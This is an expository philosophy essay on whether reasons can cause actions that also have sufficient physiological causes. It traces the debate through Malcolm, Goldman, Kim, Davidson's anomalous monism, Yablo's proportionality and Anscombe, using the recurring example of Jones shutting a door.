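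Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. Like Melden, he thinks the man's reason and action are conceptually linked. If the man wants his hat, believes he must climb to get it, and nothing stops or deters him, he will climb. If he doesn't climb, he doesn't really want the hat. No experiment could refute this principle, though a theory of the nervous system might show that it applies to nobody.

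But Malcolm does not conclude, as Melden did, that the want is no cause. He points out that "I wanted to get my hat" is a perfectly good answer to "What caused you to climb the ladder?" He also rejects Melden's view that physiology is irrelevant to the explanation of actions. When people offer both kinds of explanation for the same movements, he thinks that the explanations collide. Applied to Jones, his argument is:

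1. The state of Jones's nerves was sufficient, given the laws, for his arm to move as it did.
2. So his arm would have moved as it did even if he had not wanted to obey N.
3. A want explains a movement only if the movement would not have occurred without the want.
4. So Jones's wanting to obey N does not explain the movement of his arm.

Since the theory covers all our movements, the same would be true of every reason anybody has ever acted on. Malcolm goes further and thinks that purposes which never affected behaviour would not be purposes, so if mechanism is true, nobody has any. But asserting something is an intentional act, so nobody could then assert anything, including that mechanism is true. He compares this with the absurdity of saying "I am unconscious", except that other people can truly say that I am unconscious, whereas nobody could consistently assert mechanism.

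This paradox depends on the argument about Jones. If reasons can explain movements that also have sufficient causes in the nerves, a mechanist can assert mechanism, and for good reasons. In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he has not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible, and he hopes to provoke someone into a convincing defence of their compatibility.

### If Jones had not wanted to obey

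In his 1969 reply, Goldman accepted that a want can cause a movement only if the movement would not have occurred without it, setting aside cases where an event has two separate sufficient causes. But he denied that it follows from a movement's having a sufficient physiological cause that it would have occurred without the want. Suppose it is a law that Jones wants to obey when, and only when, his brain is in a certain state, Q. If Q makes his arm move, Q is sufficient for the movement. Yet if Jones had not wanted to obey, his brain would not have been in Q, and his arm would not have moved.

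Goldman seems to be right about this step. To get from 1 to 2, we have to imagine that Jones's want is gone but everything in his nerves is the same, and nothing in 1 requires that. The contraction of his muscles was also sufficient for his arm to move, but it doesn't follow that his arm would have moved whatever his nerves had done, because without the nerve impulses his muscles would not have contracted.

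In another of Malcolm's examples, a boy drops a ball and runs after it. A technician can explain each of his movements by the changing states of his nervous system, without mentioning the ball, or can control his movements by altering those states. Malcolm thinks that if we saw enough demonstrations of this sort, we would stop regarding other people as having purposes. But explaining the boy's movements is very different from controlling them. If the technician controls him, he will run to the same spot even when somebody kicks the ball the other way. If she only explains his movements, kicking the ball away changes the light that reaches his eyes, which changes the states of his nerves, and he runs somewhere else. She can explain each step without mentioning the ball, but his nerves are in the states she describes because of where the ball is.

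Goldman's reply shows that the want could have an effect even if there is a sufficient neural cause, but not that it does. When the air pressure drops, a barometer falls and a storm follows. If the connection were strict, we could say there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen, but barometers do not cause storms. Jones's want might likewise be a by-product of Q. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

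Malcolm objects that if epiphenomenalism were true, the neural state that makes people climb ladders might always have produced the intention *not* to climb. He thinks this is absurd, and Goldman could use the point against the comparison with the barometer. A state that regularly made people climb ladders would not count as an intention to stay on the ground, because what people intend depends partly on what they go on to do. But this does not explain how the want and Q are related.

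Kim argued that this question can't be left open. In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), he reopened the debate between Malcolm and Goldman, and in a passage reproduced in Agent Intellect's *quote of day* (2011), he calls the situation Goldman describes "inherently unstable". If the want and Q were each sufficient for the movement, every action would seem to have two sufficient causes, like the death of a man hit by two gunmen at the same moment. Goldman could answer that the gunmen fired independently, whereas the want and Q always occur together. But the more he stresses this, the less they look like two causes, and we might as well call them two parts of one cause. Nobody thinks that Jones's want moves his arm directly, so if it moves his arm at all, it must do so through Q and the nerves.

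Kim generalised the point into the principle that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation" (quoted from the abstract of *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), the Spanish version of his paper). He thinks both explanations of Jones's movement can be correct, but only if the want and Q are identical or one depends on the other.

### Davidson's three principles

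Davidson had already proposed an identity, though not between kinds of mental and physical event. His "Mental Events" (1970) starts from three principles that look inconsistent:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. Where one event causes another, some strict law covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict and explain mental events.

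For example, somebody who sinks a ship must have noticed, judged and decided things, and these mental events helped cause the sinking. By the second principle, some strict law covers the decision and the movement it caused. By the third principle, that law is not about decisions, though it is natural to infer that it is.

The third principle is the hardest to accept. Davidson connects it with the standards we use when we say what people think and want. We look for the most coherent story about Jones, so we interpret him as more or less reasonable. If he says he wants the room warm and then opens a window, we may decide that he was joking, or that he believes the air outside is warmer. A physiologist can measure the voltage in a nerve without having to interpret the nerve as reasonable. Davidson concludes that no strict law could connect mental and physical descriptions, though he grants that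 readers may not find his argument conclusive.

Davidson reconciles the principles by distinguishing events, which cause one another however we describe them, from laws, which use particular words. Suppose that Jones's hearing the order caused his arm to move. Some strict law must cover these two events, and since no strict law uses words like "hearing" or "order", it must use physical ones. The hearing therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson calls this view anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events are physical events, and it is anomalous because no strict law connects them under their mental descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* notes that the identity follows precisely *because* there are no such laws, whereas most philosophers had supposed that laws connecting mind and brain were the only evidence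 for it.

By Davidson's very broad test, an event is mental if it has a description that uses a word like "believe", "intend" or "notice" in an essential way. If two stars collide in distant space just as Jones notices a pencil rolling across his desk, we can describe the collision as the one that occurred when Jones noticed his pencil, which makes it a mental event. Davidson accepts this because he wants to show that every mental event is physical, and it does no harm to include some that nobody would call mental.

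Anomalous monism gives a better reply to Malcolm than Goldman's law does. Malcolm considered the suggestion that a man's having an intention just is his being in a neural state. Citing Kim, he objected that its supporters would have to show how the *property* of having the intention could be identical with the property of being in that state. But they would have to show this only if Kim is right that each event consists in something's having a certain property. On Davidson's view, one event can have two different properties, as one blow can be both painful and illegal. If Jones's coming to want to obey was the event that set off the impulses in his arm, we cannot take away the want and leave the neural cause of those impulses in place. This argument needs no law linking wants to brain states.

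### Which properties do the work

Kim thought that Davidson's account let mental events be causes but gave their mental properties no causal role. According to the abstract of his paper *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), anomalous monism "makes the mental irrelevant". On Davidson's account, the event in Jones's brain caused the movement only because some strict law covers the two, and strict laws mention only physical properties. The event was also a desire to obey N, but its being a desire seems to have contributed nothing. Similarly, if a dictionary falls off a shelf and breaks a vase, it does so because of its weight, not because it contains a definition of "vase".

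A follower of Davidson can correctly reply that events, not properties, are causes, so the dictionary's fall caused the breakage however we describe it, but this doesn't answer the complaint. Davidson held that a reason *explains* an action by being its cause, yet the definition on page 900 doesn't explain why the vase broke, even though it was in the book that broke it.

We know the definition played no part in breaking the vase because the dictionary would have broken it even if its pages had been blank. To test Jones's want in the same way, we would have to imagine an event physically just like the one in his brain that was not a wanting to obey. Davidson holds that mental characteristics depend on physical ones, so two events that are physically alike cannot differ mentally. If he is right, no such event is possible, and the test cannot show whether the want made a difference.

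The objection also applies to views other than Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) sets out its two usual premises. One is that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The other is that physical effects do not systematically have two sufficient causes, since it would be an "intolerable coincidence" if two separate processes produced the same movement every time somebody acted. If Jones's want is distinct from what goes on in his nerves, it therefore seems not to cause his movement. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem.

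### Pigeons and proportion

Stephen Yablo thinks that we use this reasoning correctly in some cases and wrongly in others. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he takes an example from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, in which a boy stands at a window before dawn, giving orders to the town. The boy points to the east, and the sun comes up. The sun would have come up anyway, so his pointing had nothing to do with it. But his nerves and muscles were also enough to make his finger move, so by the same reasoning his decision to point had nothing to do with the movement. Yablo thinks that we should accept the conclusion about the sun and reject the one about the finger.

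Yablo's reason is that a sufficient cause does not make the things it includes causally irrelevant. In his best-known example, a pigeon called Sophie has been trained to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but we would not infer that its being red was irrelevant, because being red is part of being scarlet. He suggests that a mental state is part of its accompanying brain state in the same sense.

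He also thinks that the red is a better candidate for the cause than the scarlet. He says that one thing "screens off" another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the one been present without the other. He then proposes that something is a cause only if none of its parts screens it off, and it screens off whatever it is part of. He calls this proportionality, and it works out as follows for Sophie:

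- If the target had been red but not scarlet, say crimson, she would still have pecked. So the red screens off the scarlet, and the scarlet is not proportional to the peck.
- If the target had been coloured but not red, say green, she would not have pecked. So its being coloured does not screen off the red, and is too general to be the cause.
- The red passes both tests.

The same applies to Jones. Let Q include the exact timing of every impulse in his brain. If he had wanted to obey N but a few hundred neurons had fired slightly later, he would still have shut the door, so his wanting to obey N screens off Q. If he had only wanted to do something or other, and not to obey N, he might have gone on reading.

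| Effect | Too general | Proportional | Too specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie pecks | The target was coloured | The target was red | The target was scarlet |
| Jones shuts the door | He wanted to do something | He wanted to do as N asked | His brain was in exactly state Q |

Which cause is proportional depends on the effect. If we want to know why Jones's hand followed one path to the door and not another two centimetres lower, his wanting to obey is too general, and something like Q will be the proportional cause. So the want does not make the physiological explanation redundant. But if the shutting of the door and the hand's moving along that path were one event, as a follower of Davidson will say, they had the same causes, and proportionality can only be a rule about which of those causes to mention in an explanation. Many philosophers now treat it this way. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality*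 (2021) reports that Yablo claims at least that the red is preferable as a cause, and more strongly that the scarlet did not cause the peck.

The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* explains the trouble with the stronger claim. Drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death, although any deadly poison would have killed him. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. "She saw a red target, or got food, or felt a tickle" then seems more proportional than "She saw a red target", but nobody would call it the real cause. A defender can exclude such artificial combinations by requiring causes to be reasonably natural, but then has to say what makes wanting to obey N natural enough.

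Others doubt that wants are related to brain states as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that wants and brain states fail several conditions for that relation, including that specific versions of the same general property must exclude each other. A target cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over, but perhaps one brain could be in two states at once that each amounted to wanting to obey. This is a fair objection to the exact comparison, but Yablo's reply to the exclusion problem needs only the weaker claim that nobody could be in Q without having the want.

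Even that is doubtful for some mental states. If Anscombe is right about the belief that the bank is open on Thursdays, a man who had never heard of banks could have a brain exactly like Jones's and not have the belief. His legs would presumably still carry him out of the chair, which suggests that the belief as such has no effect. Yablo answers that only a *part* of a cause can disqualify it by screening it off. Requiring that nothing at all screen off a cause is far too strong. Suppose one effect has several candidate causes, and for any two of them there is an even chance that the effect would have occurred with one and without the other. Each candidate then has one chance in four of surviving its comparison with any other, and with *n* candidates the probability that none survives every comparison is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ. This is 56 per cent for two candidates and over 99 per cent for six,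 so almost nothing would have a cause.

He adds an example of his own, in which he gets anxious whenever he believes that he is in Paris. He might think of Paris in countless ways, such as by its baguettes or its cigarettes. "He believed that he was in Paris" covers them all, which no description of what goes on inside his head would do, so it explains his anxiety better than any such description could.

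### A convenient way of speaking

Anscombe thought that the threat to reasons came from the level of particles rather than nerves. In "The Causation of Action" she argues that if strict determinism held among the particles of which everything consists, our descriptions of what people do and why would only be "a highly convenient, nay indispensable, *façon de parler*". The particles would do all the causing. Similarly, we say that a wall in a cartoon film made a ball bounce back, though both images come from the projector and neither acts on the other. On this view, people and their reasons would cause nothing, like the images of the wall and the ball.

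Mayr (2022), in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, asks why a complete physiological explanation should worry Anscombe, since she denies that "To keep the heat in" gives a cause. One answer is that she also recognises mental causes, such as the face at the window that makes a child jump back. Another is that she calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Mayr takes her to mean, among other things, that Jones would not have made those movements if he had not known what he was doing. Commentators dispute this reading. If it is correct, she cannot say that it makes no difference to Jones's knowledge whether the particles alone cause his movements.

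The argument applies even if particles do not follow strict laws everywhere. A chance event in a distant star would make universal determinism false without giving Jones's reasons a causal role. Mayr therefore considers only the physical events that make up things like people, wants and actions, and supposes that earlier physical events make each of these events inevitable. He holds that the wants and actions would still have effects.

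Mayr's counterexample comes from Humphreys, a philosopher of science, who described how several small-scale states might fuse into one. While the fusion lasts, the original states no longer exist separately, as perhaps happens when particles become entangled in quantum physics. The fused state must then cause whatever comes next, because nothing else is there to produce it. Yet the original states may still make the fusion inevitable, and the fusion may make what follows inevitable. Mayr adds, citing Yablo's idea of proportionality, that if somewhat different states could have produced the same fused state, the fused state explains the result better than the original states do.

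The example shows that Anscombe's conclusion does not follow from determinism alone. But it has little bearing on Jones, whose neurons do not appear to merge or vanish when he wants something. A physiologist would find them all in place and firing, so they remain rival causes. In the ordinary case, the argument must rest mainly on the point about proportionality, which does not require fusion. Mayr concludes that intentional action does not require physical indeterminism, at least in animals other than human beings.

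### Two questions and one arm

Elaborate attempts to reconcile physiological explanations with reasons may seem unnecessary. Anscombe's three enquiries into the shutting of the door call for different answers, and Melden held that biological causes are "wholly irrelevant" to understanding actions. If "What made Jones's arm move?" and "What was he shutting the door for?" are different questions, their answers need not compete.

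Physiological explanations and explanations by reasons answer different questions, but they can still conflict, because the answer to one question can show that the other rests on a mistake. Malcolm describes a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. "What made the door open?" and "What did he open the door for?" are different questions. Yet once we know about the mechanism, we can no longer say that he opened the door, so there is no such action for his purpose to explain.

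Jones could not have shut the door with his arm unless the arm had moved. If it would have moved in the same way whatever he wanted, then his wants made no difference to whether the door shut. This holds even if nerves cause only the motion of his arm and not his action.

In *Reasons and the First-Person*, Campbell (2013) finds support for the idea that physiology and reasons answer different questions in Kim's later work, where Kim explains actions from the agent's point of view and by his reasons. Campbell argues that, despite what Kim says, this account points towards a pluralism about explanation that might resolve the problem of exclusion. Such a pluralism fits Jones's answer, "To keep the heat in". He is telling us what he saw in shutting the door, and no description of his nerves could tell us that or contradict it.

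But Jones is also explaining why the door is shut, and physiology could show that explanation to be wrong. The pluralist needs Goldman's point, or something like it, that movements with sufficient causes in the nerves may still depend on what a person wants. If a physiologist discovered that Jones's arm would have swung the door shut even when he was determined to leave it open, nobody would go on explaining the shutting by his wish to keep the heat in, even though the physiologist had been asking a different question from theirs.
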